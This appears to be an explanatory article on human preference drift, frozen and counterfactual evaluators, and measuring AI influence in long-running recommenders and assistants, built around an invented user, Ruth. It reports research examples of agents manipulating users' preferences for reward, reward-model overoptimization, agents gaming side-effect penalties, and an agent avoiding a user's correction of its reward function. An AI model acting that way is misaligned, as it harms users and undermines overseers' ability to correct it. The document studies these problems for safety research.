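# Human preference drift and outdated evaluators in long-running AI systems

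## What an evaluator is, why designers freeze it, and how it goes out of date

Human preference drift is change over time in what people want. It becomes a problem for an AI system when designers judge the system by a record of what people wanted in the past. A news recommender, shopping assistant or chatbot may run for years on such a record. The designers may simply not have updated it, or they may hold it fixed on purpose, because a system scored on people's current wants could raise its score by changing those wants. In either case, people's wants keep changing, often for reasons unrelated to the system, and the record goes out of date.

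### Agents, policies, rewards and evaluators

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores. The *agent* is the system that acts. At each step, the agent takes an action, which together with the current state of the world determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, in each state. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of these numbers. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead that sum extends, which can be much shorter than the time the system will run.

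An *evaluator* is whatever scores an AI system's behavior. It can be a reward function written by hand, a reward model learned from people's judgments, or a model of one person's preferences. In a video game, the score can serve as the evaluator, but for a goal like "keep this person well informed", designers have to build one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A good evaluator keeps the observed reward close to the intended one.

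The best-known evaluators are the reward models used to train chatbots. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback works. Designers first train a language model to imitate example replies. They then sample pairs of replies from that model, ask people which reply in each pair they prefer, and fit a reward model to the answers. Finally, they train the language model further so that its replies score well under the reward model. The fitting assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one reply to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first reply's reward minus the second's. If the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either reply. If they differ by 1, the person picks the reply with the higher reward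 about 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88 per cent. The reward model's scores therefore reflect the preferences of the people who were asked, at the time they were asked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a reward model "only a proxy for human preference".

### Why designers freeze the evaluator

If the evaluator is the person's own approval from moment to moment, the agent can raise its score by changing the person's tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Training the assistant for her future satisfaction instead favours soothing her worries about her health, because this yields more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating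 badly but content.

A toy model from the same paper, with illustrative numbers, shows how the planning horizon affects whether an agent does better by changing a person's preferences. Leaving Bob alone earns the agent 10 points a step. Showing him conspiracy material loses 100 points the first time, because he dislikes it, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who awards 100 points each time he is shown more. Over two steps, showing him the material totals 0 points and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. An agent that plans three or more steps ahead therefore does best by converting Bob, though nobody asked for that and Bob would have objected at the start.

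Something like this might also happen outside a toy model. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to collect more "likes". Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, argue that a recommender can do well by making people's preferences more predictable instead of serving the tastes they have. Both papers present this as a possibility, without measurements on real people.

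Repairing the score by rewarding only good changes in preference would require somebody to specify which preferences are good. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* when it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. They would rather remove the incentive to influence delicate states than try to specify the right direction for that influence.

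Freezing is the simplest way to attempt this. A *frozen evaluator* is one that the designers fix at some date, usually deployment, and do not change afterwards. In symbols, the designers replace a sum of rewards R(θₜ), where θₜ stands for the person's state of mind at step t, with a sum of rewards R(θ₀), where θ₀ is her state of mind at the start. In Bob's case every helping of conspiracy material now scores −100, the later ones included, and three steps of influence come to −300 against 30 for restraint. Converting him no longer pays. (Designers can also build a *counterfactual evaluator*, from the preferences people would have had if the system had acted in some default way.)

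Freezing the evaluator is a weaker remedy than this suggests. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers froze it, the policy that scores best is to keep him one and to win him back if he recovers. Freezing also doesn't remove every reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. An assistant scored by that ambition pushes him into poetry, and he is miserable.

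Their example of a therapy chatbot shows a less obvious problem. The designers learn a reward model from Charlie while he endorses some unhealthy habits of thought, and the chatbot keeps encouraging those habits even if he would have come to question them without its help. The evaluator fails here because of *staleness*, the gap between the preferences an evaluator encodes and those it ought to encode now.

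### Ruth's five years

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds of change. On day one, Ruth answers a few hundred questions about which of two articles she would rather read or which of two purchases she would rather make. Her assistant's designers fit a preference model to her answers and freeze it. For the next five years, the assistant chooses her news and plans her purchases, and the model scores the results. At the start, Ruth is well paid and childless. She follows professional cycling, spends freely on her own bicycle and opposes higher military spending. In the second year, she has a child and cuts her working hours. In the third, a war breaks out not far away, and her politics change. Sometime in the fourth, she gets tired of cycling. The model still scores race reports, expensive wheels and columns against rearmament highly.

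One could say that Ruth's preferences changed three times and leave it there. But an evaluator ought not to treat all of this alike.

Take the child first. Ruth's income has dropped, her evenings have gone and she needs a cot. These are changes of *circumstance*. She may care about comfort, thrift and safety exactly as much as she did before, and simply need different things to get them. (She may also find that parenthood has altered what she cares about, in which case one event has done two kinds of work.)

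The war is harder to classify. Perhaps Ruth used to think an invasion in her part of the world impossible and now thinks it likely. In that case she wanted to be safe all along, and a *factual belief* about what keeps her safe has changed. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to describe this as a change in her reward function. Or perhaps her *values* have changed, and on the same facts she now ranks her country's defence above lower taxes when she once didn't. The cycling looks like a change in values, if we count taste as a value, since no new fact or pay rise would bring the pleasure back. But one should still check whether she has just had enough for one season, as people who have just eaten breakfast don't want more but still like breakfast.

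Ruth's answers may also vary because of *noise*, so that she answers the same question differently on Tuesday and on Friday for no reason worth recording. How often this happens depends on the question. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), more than 400 participants decided which of two hypothetical kidney patients should get a transplant, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 per cent of the time.

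These changes clustered on cases that participants found difficult, which suggests that they came partly from how people deliberate and can't all be averaged away as noise. Some participants also came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an evaluator should ignore the change, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not reveal why someone changed, and that designers would need people's reasons as well.

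This is a problem for Ruth's model, which contains only choices. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would output if run on her now. That output mixes her values with her beliefs, mood and habitual errors. Some of the gap may have been there from the start. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that training from human feedback assumes people can make stable judgments on the spot, but they may judge an answer differently after acting on it and seeing what happened. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that scoring by the preferences people express during an interaction favours their earlier or momentary states, including ones they will regret.

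### What a frozen evaluator can still get right

Freezing the evaluator need not mean freezing its inputs. Compare two records of how Ruth buys food. One stores her choice: she takes the good basket, not the cheap one. The other stores a rule that mentions her income:

score = quality − 60 × price ÷ weekly income

Suppose, again for illustration, that the good basket has quality 10 and costs 90 euros, while the cheap basket has quality 7 and costs 60. On day one Ruth earns 900 euros a week. The good basket scores 10 − 6 = 4 and the cheap one 7 − 4 = 3, so the rule selects the good basket, which matches the stored choice. In the second year she earns 450 euros a week. The good basket now scores 10 − 12 = −2 and the cheap one 7 − 8 = −1, so the unchanged rule switches to the cheap basket, as Ruth herself would. The stored choice is still the good basket, which she can no longer afford.

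So a change in circumstances makes an evaluator outdated only if the evaluator didn't take those circumstances into account. In principle, the same is true of a change in factual beliefs. A model that stored Ruth's wish for safety and an up-to-date estimate of the danger could have revised its scores for those columns on rearmament by itself.

The first problem is that the rule has to be right about incomes Ruth has never had. She was well paid when she gave her day-one answers, so they barely constrain the number 60. The designers would have to ask her what she would buy on half the money or use the pattern from other people, and a childless person's guesses about life with a baby are not the best evidence. The second problem is that an input is one more thing to interfere with. Everitt and colleagues treat inappropriate influence on the information that reaches a reward function as a separate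 form of tampering. Beliefs are an especially difficult input, because an evaluator that scores by whatever Ruth currently believes can reward the assistant for misinforming her. Carroll and colleagues note that the designers could avoid this by scoring according to what she would want if her beliefs were correct, but then they have to decide which beliefs are correct.

Making Ruth's values an input too would keep the evaluator from going out of date, because it would score each step by her current state of mind. But on its most natural reading, this is the moment-by-moment approval score again, and it brings back the incentive that freezing was meant to remove. Carroll and colleagues make this point against the suggestion of simply adding the person's state of mind to the state of the world. Designers can use circumstances as inputs with fairly little downside, but with values they have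 to choose between an evaluator that can go out of date and one that lets the assistant gain by influencing the person's values.

### When the outputs change and the people do not

Reward models can also fail when human preferences have not changed, and this failure is easily confused with drift. A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of replies from the original language model. Further training then pushes the policy towards different kinds of replies, on which the reward model has little or no data. Ackermann and colleagues report that the score keeps rising while the quality of the replies, as judged by humans, levels off or falls. They show that this can happen even with unlimited comparison data, because the reward model that best fits human judgments of the old replies is generally not the one that best fits judgments of the new ones.

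*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. Similarly, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if longer answers tended to win in the preference comparisons, training can produce needlessly long answers. Neither case involves a change in people's preferences.

Ruth's assistant could have both problems at once, and *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lists both drifting preferences and overoptimization as possible problems. In principle, one can tell them apart by asking Ruth the day-one questions again, each several times because her answers are noisy. If the model no longer predicts her answers, Ruth has changed. If it still predicts them well but misjudges what the assistant now produces, the problem is with the outputs.

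The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Ackermann and colleagues correct their reward model without collecting any new judgments. They reweight the old comparisons, so that a pair counts for more if the current policy is likelier to produce it than the original model was. The weight is a ratio, and the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other appears in both the numerator and the denominator. It cancels only if people would still choose as they did then. Ruth's views on military spending changed after the war, so reweighting her old answers gives a better-targeted estimate of what she used to think. Another common precaution, a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, doesn't help with drift either. An assistant that behaves in year five exactly as it did in week one can still be acting on outdated preferences, such as by planning to buy wheels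 for a woman who has sold her bicycle.

How much this matters for Ruth depends on whether her wants change enough in five years, and whether the resulting mistakes are serious enough, to outweigh the protection that freezing provides. It also depends on whether anyone can separate *exogenous drift*, the change that would have happened without the assistant's actions, from *induced drift*, the change that those actions caused, whether or not the assistant aimed at it. The war changed Ruth's politics, but two years of news picked by the assistant may have changed them too. An obvious thing to try is asking her again every so often and updating the evaluator from her answers. This *re-anchoring* might keep the evaluator current, or it might mostly restore the incentive to influence her that freezing was supposed to remove.

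## Telling exogenous drift from change the system caused

To tell how much of the change in Ruth's politics her assistant caused, we have to compare her politics now with what they would have been without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues provide a formal framework for this comparison, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP).

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set S of states of the world, a set A of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set Θ of possible states of mind. Each θ in Θ covers anything about the person that affects how she evaluates the agent's behavior, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function now covers the world and the person together:

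T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The agent's actions can therefore change Ruth's mind as well as her surroundings, and her mind can also change while the agent does nothing. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), so Ruth can score the same newspaper column differently in year one and year five.

Suppose the agent follows an *inaction policy*, which takes a do-nothing action at every step. Ruth's state of mind still follows some course θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The transitions are partly random, so there is a probability distribution over the courses it might follow, which Carroll and colleagues call the *natural reward evolution*. A policy *influences* the person if it leads to any other distribution. The inaction policy is the *comparator*, the default behavior against which one measures influence, and the course preferences would take under it is the *natural baseline*.

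Under this definition, an assistant can influence Ruth by keeping her preferences the same. If she would have tired of cycling in the fourth year, but the assistant keeps her interested with a steady supply of good race reports, it has influenced her even though nobody would notice a change. Ruth's history alone can't show whether the assistant influenced her, because the definition compares probabilities and her history contains only one outcome.

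The definition does not measure the size of an influence, so shifting a probability from 0.500 to 0.501 counts just as much as turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. *Constructive Alignment* instead proposes measuring the distance between the person's expected state of mind under the system's policy and under a reference policy. Designers would cap both the total distance over time and the distance at any one step. Because this measure compares expected states, it can miss large changes in individuals. Suppose everyone's liking for a political party would have stayed at 0.5, and a recommender gives each user an even chance of ending up at 0.2 or 0.8. The expected liking is still 0.5, so the measured distance is zero even though the recommender has shifted every user's liking by 0.3.

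### Three baselines from work on side effects

The idea of comparing an agent with inaction comes from research on side effects, the damage an agent does to things its designers forgot to mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

total reward = task reward − β × distance(current state, baseline state)

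Here β sets the weight of side effects relative to the task. The paper compares three baseline states. The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had behaved as it did until the previous step and then done nothing.

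We can apply these to Ruth, using illustrative numbers and setting β to 1. Her support for military spending was 0.2 on day one, and the war has raised it to 0.7. The assistant can do nothing or talk her down to 0.3, where she would stay.

| Baseline | Penalty for leaving her at 0.7 | Penalty for talking her back to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.5 at every step | 0.1 at every step |
| Inaction since the start | 0 | 0.4 at every step |
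| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0.4 once |

With the starting-state baseline, what the war did to Ruth's views counts as damage, and the assistant scores better by undoing it. (A frozen evaluator, by contrast, includes no direct penalty for her having changed.)

Krakovna and colleagues observed the same kind of interference in a simulation. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. Under the starting-state baseline, agents took the sushi off the belt with two of the three distance measures tested, because the original state can't be restored once the customer has eaten it. With the third measure, the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so removing the sushi gained nothing. Under either inaction baseline, the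 agents left the sushi alone.

The inaction baseline also has a fault. In another simulation from the same paper, the agent earns 50 points for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. Some agents rescued the vase, collected the points and put it back on the belt, because the vase was broken in the world where they had done nothing. Something similar could happen if Ruth asked her assistant to help her enjoy opera. The assistant earns its reward when she first enjoys a performance. After that it is penalized at every step, because she would never have come to like opera without its help. It then scores highest by putting her off opera again.

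The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes the agent for each change only once, when the agent makes it. Krakovna and colleagues preferred it in 2018, but in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) recommended running the comparison from the start instead. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to turn back and close the door. Similarly, suppose Ruth's assistant, looking for a discount on wheels, signs her up to a mailing list that also promotes gambling. From the next step on, the baseline includes her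 growing taste for betting, so the assistant gains nothing by taking her off the list.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that neither form of inaction is a satisfactory baseline for an impact penalty. An agent should undo the by-products of completing a task, such as a door left open, but not the results of the task, such as a rescued vase. Lindner et al. find that existing baselines either allow both kinds of undoing or discourage both.

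The inaction baseline is the right one for the narrower job of sorting drift by its cause, because induced drift includes the effects of actions the assistant took four years ago. The stepwise baseline would treat everything the assistant had already done to Ruth as part of the natural course of events, and in a long-running system those past actions could account for most of the influence that matters.

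It is still unclear what "doing nothing" means. Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. They also note that an earlier proposal compared the agent with never having been deployed, which differs from being deployed and idle because an agent's presence can have effects. If Ruth's assistant were installed but silent, she might go without news for a while. If she had never had it, she would have subscribed to a newspaper, whose editors might also have influenced her views. Both are natural baselines. For a recommender, which has to show something, one might use random recommendations as the baseline instead.

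Lindner and colleagues also worry about environments in which small disturbances have large effects. Almost anything the agent does there makes the world very different from the baseline, so the penalty either stops the agent from acting or has to be too weak to prevent harm. Comparing distributions of preferences helps a little. A different headline in March may change whom Ruth meets for the rest of the year without making her any more likely to end up on the left or the right.

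### When causes interact

Even with an agreed comparator, the assistant's share of a change can depend on the order in which we count the causes. Suppose Ruth's liking for defence articles, on a scale from 0 to 1, would end up at these illustrative values in four versions of her life.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the war** | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **With the war** | 0.60 | 0.75 |

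On its own, the war adds 0.10 and the assistant adds 0.05. Together they add 0.25, perhaps because the war makes Ruth read articles she would otherwise have scrolled past. If we count the assistant first, its share is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, and the war gets the remaining 0.20. If we count the war first, its share is 0.10 and the assistant's is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. Averaging the two orders is a reasonable convention and gives the assistant 0.10, but no fact about Ruth makes that figure more accurate than 0.05 or 0.15.

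Measuring influence against inaction means choosing one of these orders. The inaction policy removes the assistant's actions but not the war, so the natural baseline is 0.60 and the induced drift is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. This choice is defensible because the assistant was operating during a war and its designers could have allowed for that. But the effect of adding the war, given the assistant, is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20. The two effects sum to 0.35, which is more than the whole change.

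The interaction could also mislead designers who measure the assistant's influence by experiment. If they compared people with and without the assistant in a peaceful year, they would find an effect of 0.05. If they then subtracted this from Ruth's wartime 0.75, they would estimate her natural baseline at 0.70 instead of 0.60 and mistake two thirds of the induced drift for exogenous drift.

### Follow exogenous drift and ignore induced drift?

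If the designers knew exactly how Ruth's preferences would have changed without the assistant, they might decide to update the evaluator for those changes but not for changes the assistant caused.

Ruth's father has an assistant too, and he develops dementia. He was careful with money all his life and now wants to send it to anyone who phones. He used to love long, noisy dinners and now wants to eat early and in quiet. The assistant caused neither change, so under the rule it should go along with both. But it seems kind to arrange quiet suppers for him and negligent to arrange the payments. The same disease caused both preferences, so their cause can't distinguish them. *Constructive Alignment* mentions that bioethicists separate autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or pathology. On that kind of account, the test would be whether he still understands what a payment will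 cost him.

Propaganda raises a different difficulty. Suppose a foreign government's disinformation campaign, rather than the war, changed Ruth's politics. Her assistant had no part in this, so under the rule it should follow her new views. But if it then shows her that a story was fabricated and she changes her mind back, the evaluator ignores that change because the assistant induced it. Drift is also exogenous only relative to a particular system. Changes that one company's recommender causes in Ruth are exogenous to another company's assistant, and vice versa, so each system could take the other's manipulation as given.

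The rule goes wrong in the opposite direction when a system teaches. Ruth asks her assistant to teach her statistics, and a year later she can't bear most of the columns she used to enjoy. The assistant caused this change by doing what she asked, but under the rule it keeps choosing columns to suit the tastes she had before she learned statistics. Carroll and colleagues observe that for educational assistants and therapy chatbots, beneficial influence may be the main thing the system offers.

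*Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. Any change a tutor would also have caused then counts as natural, and Ruth gets better columns. But choosing the comparator already involves much of the judgment about which influence is acceptable. The designers would choose a tutor because they already think tutors change people in acceptable ways, and they could equally well measure influence against a tutor who bullies his pupils.

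The last case is a society in which everyone uses such an assistant. If Ruth stopped using hers, she would still be influenced by friends, journalists and politicians whose own assistants had influenced them. Suppose each assistant directly shifts its user's opinion by 0.02, and people also shift by 0.9 times the average shift around them. If x is the average shift, then x = 0.02 + 0.9x, so x = 0.20. In a large population, removing one person's assistant barely changes the average, so that person still shifts by about 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. Testing users one at a time would therefore show an effect of only 0.02 per assistant, but switching off all the assistants would remove the whole 0.20. Researchers would also have no unaffected group with which to measure the larger effect. People who lived before the assistants existed would be a poor comparison because they also lived through different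 events.

### Exogenous change and legitimate change

These cases suggest that the rule conflates whether the system caused a change with whether the evaluator should follow it. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* addresses the second question. It argues that human values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that because AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change, they should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An evaluator that ignored everything Ruth learned from her statistics lessons would seem to prevent a legitimate change.

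The formalism of Carroll and colleagues cannot distinguish the two kinds of change. Bob's numbers from the conspiracy example also fit a story in which he hates his first physiotherapy session, which scores −100, and afterwards values every session at 100. The mathematical structure is the same, but few people would object to the assistant in this story. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make influence look desirable, so the structure alone may not determine what the system should do.

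Some researchers look at how the change came about. Keswani and colleagues suggest that if a person deliberated over all the information in front of them, the later judgment may be better formed, and designers could give it more weight than the earlier one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a rubric for judging whether an AI system has distorted a user's values in a conversation. A distortion must be attributable to the AI, so conflicts that come from therapy, a religious community or other people don't count. A change that the AI caused also doesn't count if the user thought it over and feels that the new view is authentically theirs, or if the AI corrected a factual mistake and the user's values adjusted.

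Its weak point is that it relies on the user's own feeling of authenticity. A successful manipulator would produce that feeling too, and so would a recommender that changed someone's tastes a little in each session over three years.

Another possible test is whether the person steered the change and could have stopped it. Ruth's statistics lessons pass, since she asked for them and could have quit at any time. A campaign of fabricated stories fails if she never knew how it was changing her. But nobody steers dementia, and it would be cruel to use that as a reason to disregard everything her father now wants. Parenthood is also a hard case, because Ruth chose to have a child but couldn't have changed her mind halfway through the first year. Control probably matters, but it doesn't seem to be the only thing that makes a change legitimate.

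Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann on the difficulty of specifying legitimate influence, and propose a test that tries to avoid having to specify it. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, in every state of mind they could reach, the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. This permits some influence. In Bob's case only inaction passes, and *Constructive Alignment* objects that the same would probably happen in many real situations.

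*Constructive Alignment* instead combines its caps on influence with further constraints. For example, factual errors that affect the person's preferences should not grow, and the person should endorse the overall course when looking back from the end. Alice, who eats badly and is content, might well pass the endorsement test, so much depends on the caps, whose size the paper does not specify. The paper also concedes that comparison with what would happen without intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

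### The case for keeping the rule

The best argument for following exogenous drift and ignoring induced drift rests on how changes get selected, and it holds even if exogenous changes are no better. If the evaluator follows the changes Ruth's assistant causes in her, training will favour whichever changes raise the assistant's score. Age, parenthood and war change her too, but not because the new preferences are easier to satisfy. An evaluator that follows her father's preferences as dementia changes them may serve him badly, but it gives the assistant no reason to make him ill. So the rule can be wrong about particular preferences and still remove the incentive that led designers to freeze the evaluator.

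It also spares the designers from deciding which political opinions are an improvement, which few of Ruth's neighbours would want a software company to do. Krakovna and colleagues took a similar view of side effects in 2020. Their baseline represents what happens by default, which may be bad, and they use it to filter out whatever the agent didn't cause. Dementia and propaganda are still problems if an assistant takes this approach, but families, doctors, courts and journalists already deal with both, if imperfectly.

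The rule therefore seems reasonable as a default, as long as somebody other than the assistant grants any exceptions. Ruth could agree in advance that her statistics lessons may change which columns the evaluator favours, but not how it scores arguments about defence. Her father could name a person to decide which of his new wishes the assistant should act on. Any request for an exception would need a check that the assistant hadn't prompted it, because otherwise the assistant could get permission to change people by persuading them to ask.

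Exceptions of this kind wouldn't help in the society where everyone has an assistant, because each user's natural baseline already includes the influence of other people's assistants. With the illustrative figures above, designers who applied the rule perfectly to each user would ignore a shift of 0.02 and follow one of 0.18, even though the assistants together caused both.

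## How counterfactual evaluators treat change in the world

If Ruth's designers accept the default rule of following exogenous drift and ignoring induced drift, they still have to build an evaluator that does this. Farquhar and colleagues offer a general method, the *path-specific objective*. Its ideal form never goes out of date, but nobody can compute it for a real person, and the approximations go out of date in different ways.

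### Scoring an action as if it left the person alone

The recipe splits the state of the world into two parts. Z is the delicate part, such as Ruth's political opinions. S is everything else, such as prices and her bank balance, and Farquhar and colleagues call it the *robust* state. At each step, the agent's action can affect both parts, each part can affect the other, and the reward can depend on either.

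Leaving Z out of the reward function doesn't protect it, because Z affects S. If the reward counts only clicks, and Ruth clicks more when she is angry, then the assistant gets more reward by making her angry. The incentive comes from a causal chain from the action, through Z, to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues break the chain by deleting the arrows from the agent's actions to Z in the model they use for scoring. They also delete the arrows from S to Z, since the assistant could otherwise change Ruth's opinions indirectly, for example by filling her house with magazines.

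Once the arrows are gone, Z has to get its value from somewhere else. The recipe uses the value Z would have had if the agent had taken some default action ā. A candidate action a then has the score

score(a) = U(π, a, Z_ā; ε)

Here U is the total reward if the agent takes action a now and follows policy π afterwards, with Z taking the values it would have had under ā. These values, Z_ā, replace Z in both the reward and the forecast of how S will develop. (The formula leaves out a constant that is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the choice.) When the assistant considers a scare story, it calculates how many clicks the story would bring if Ruth stayed as calm as she would have been under the default action. She wouldn't click more in that case, so frightening her adds no reward.

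The last symbol, ε, is the one that matters for drift. It stands for the exogenous variables, which cover whatever happens by chance or for reasons outside the model. The actual and counterfactual courses share the same ε. If a war breaks out in Ruth's third year, it also breaks out in the counterfactual world and changes her politics there too. So the ideal Z_ā includes all of the war's effects on her and none of the candidate action's. If the designers instead sampled ε again for the counterfactual world, it might contain no war, and they would be judging the assistant's wartime actions by the standards of a Ruth who had not lived through the war.

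Ruth lives only one life, so nobody observes Z_ā. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can identify path-specific effects of this kind only over a single step. After the first step, the new state S₁ affects later rewards both directly and through Z. The score should count only the direct effect, but an experimenter who changes S₁ triggers both. In a simulation, designers can rerun the same ε with a different action, but for real people they need extra assumptions or an approximation.

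### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the recipe in a toy simulation where an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The agent can take a long route, which is slow and earns little, or a short, fast one, where a person is standing in the way next to a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
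|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1, and the episode ends | 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10, and the episode ends |
| Push the person | 0, and the person ends up in the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and collects 10. As an outside measure, Farquhar and colleagues also compute an "oracle" score, which the agents never see and which subtracts 11 for pushing. The ordinary agent's oracle score is 10 − 11 = −1.

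The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path. The short way therefore earns 0, even if the agent pushes the person first. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it.

But if the person has slipped into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way and collects 10, as an evaluator that follows exogenous change should. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a clumsy version, which takes a random action 10 per cent of the time and so occasionally pushes the person by accident. After an accidental push, the agent takes the short way, for an oracle score of −11 + 10 = −1. This is better than taking the long way, which would score −11 + 1 = −10. On average the clumsy agent collects 1.43, or 0.9 by the oracle score, while the version that makes no mistakes gets 1 on both measures.

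This flexibility depends on the agent assuming that the person stays where they are *now*. Suppose the designers had instead used the person's position on day one throughout. If the person later went home, the agent would still calculate that the short way was worth nothing, and it would walk the long way round an empty path. Farquhar and colleagues describe the method both ways. Their text suggests fixing Z at its initial value, while their list of formulas uses its current value. The difference hardly matters in a short episode, but it matters a great deal over five years of Ruth's life.

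The current value also leaves out how the person got to where they are, so the clumsy agent treats someone it pushed into the river exactly like someone who slipped. Farquhar and colleagues say that in many cases this is what we want. When a person is in a river, it seems right for the agent to adapt, ideally by fetching help. It is less obviously right for a recommender that has accidentally made someone a conspiracy theorist to start catering to the new taste.

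### Filling in the preferences nobody observed

Here are some invented numbers for Ruth. Her support for military spending was 0.2 on day one. Without the assistant, it would have risen by 0.02 a year to 0.3 after five years, and the war would have added another 0.4, bringing it to 0.7. The assistant's choice of news has added 0.1, so her actual support is 0.8. Under the default rule, the evaluator should use 0.7. The table shows the values that some practical methods would use instead.

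| How the designers fill in Z | Assumed support after five years | Gap from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot from deployment | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Snapshot re-read at each decision | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Forecast rule, +0.02 a year from day one | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Simulated default policy from day one, without the war | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Simulated default policy from day one, with the war | 0.7 | 0 |

The *snapshot from deployment* is the same as the frozen evaluator. It misses drift from any cause. Farquhar and colleagues recommend it only as a last resort, when designers can record the initial state and expect relatively little change.

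The *snapshot re-read at each decision* carries over no staleness from earlier decisions. Its gap of 0.1 is the assistant's own past influence, which this method can't separate from the rest. It is close to a method that Everitt and colleagues call *current-reward-function optimization* and trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A standard agent at step k maximizes the sum of future rewards R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the reward function in place at step t. The modified agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it scores the whole future by its current reward function. At step k + 1 it does the same with Θₖ₊₁. It can't gain by changing its future reward function, because that function doesn't enter the sum.

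The method does not account for change within the planning horizon. Suppose that in her third year, when Ruth still loves cycling, the assistant is choosing a magazine subscription. Three years cost 100 euros and one year costs 45. Each year of the magazine is worth 60 euros to her while she is keen and nothing afterwards. If she stays keen, the long subscription is worth 180 − 100 = 80 euros and three yearly ones are worth 3 × (60 − 45) = 45, so an assistant using today's snapshot of her tastes buys the long one. But suppose people like Ruth have a chance of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 of still being keen in each of the subscription's three years. The long subscription is then worth 60 × 1.75 − 100 = 5 euros on average, while renewing each year only if she is still keen is worth 15 × 1.75 = 26.25. If the assistant buys the long subscription, re-reading her tastes a year later will not recover the money.

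An agent of this kind may abandon a plan partway through, so it also needs a way to deal with its own changes of course. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of the agent, using a small grid in which it can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks, and a user corrects it if the agent comes by. The first version accounts for the fact that its later actions will serve a later reward function. It gains by protecting the current one, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. The second version plans as if it would always follow the current reward function. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. An evaluator that is supposed to keep up with a person's changing preferences should use the second version.

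A *forecast rule* replaces the snapshot with a guess about how Z tends to develop by itself. Farquhar and colleagues suggest it when designers know the natural tendency but can't simulate the whole system. With a rule like the one about cycling fans, the assistant would buy the yearly subscription. The rule's staleness is its forecast error, which can be larger than a snapshot's staleness if the rule predicts change in the wrong direction. The rule in the table correctly predicts Ruth's slow drift but doesn't predict the war.

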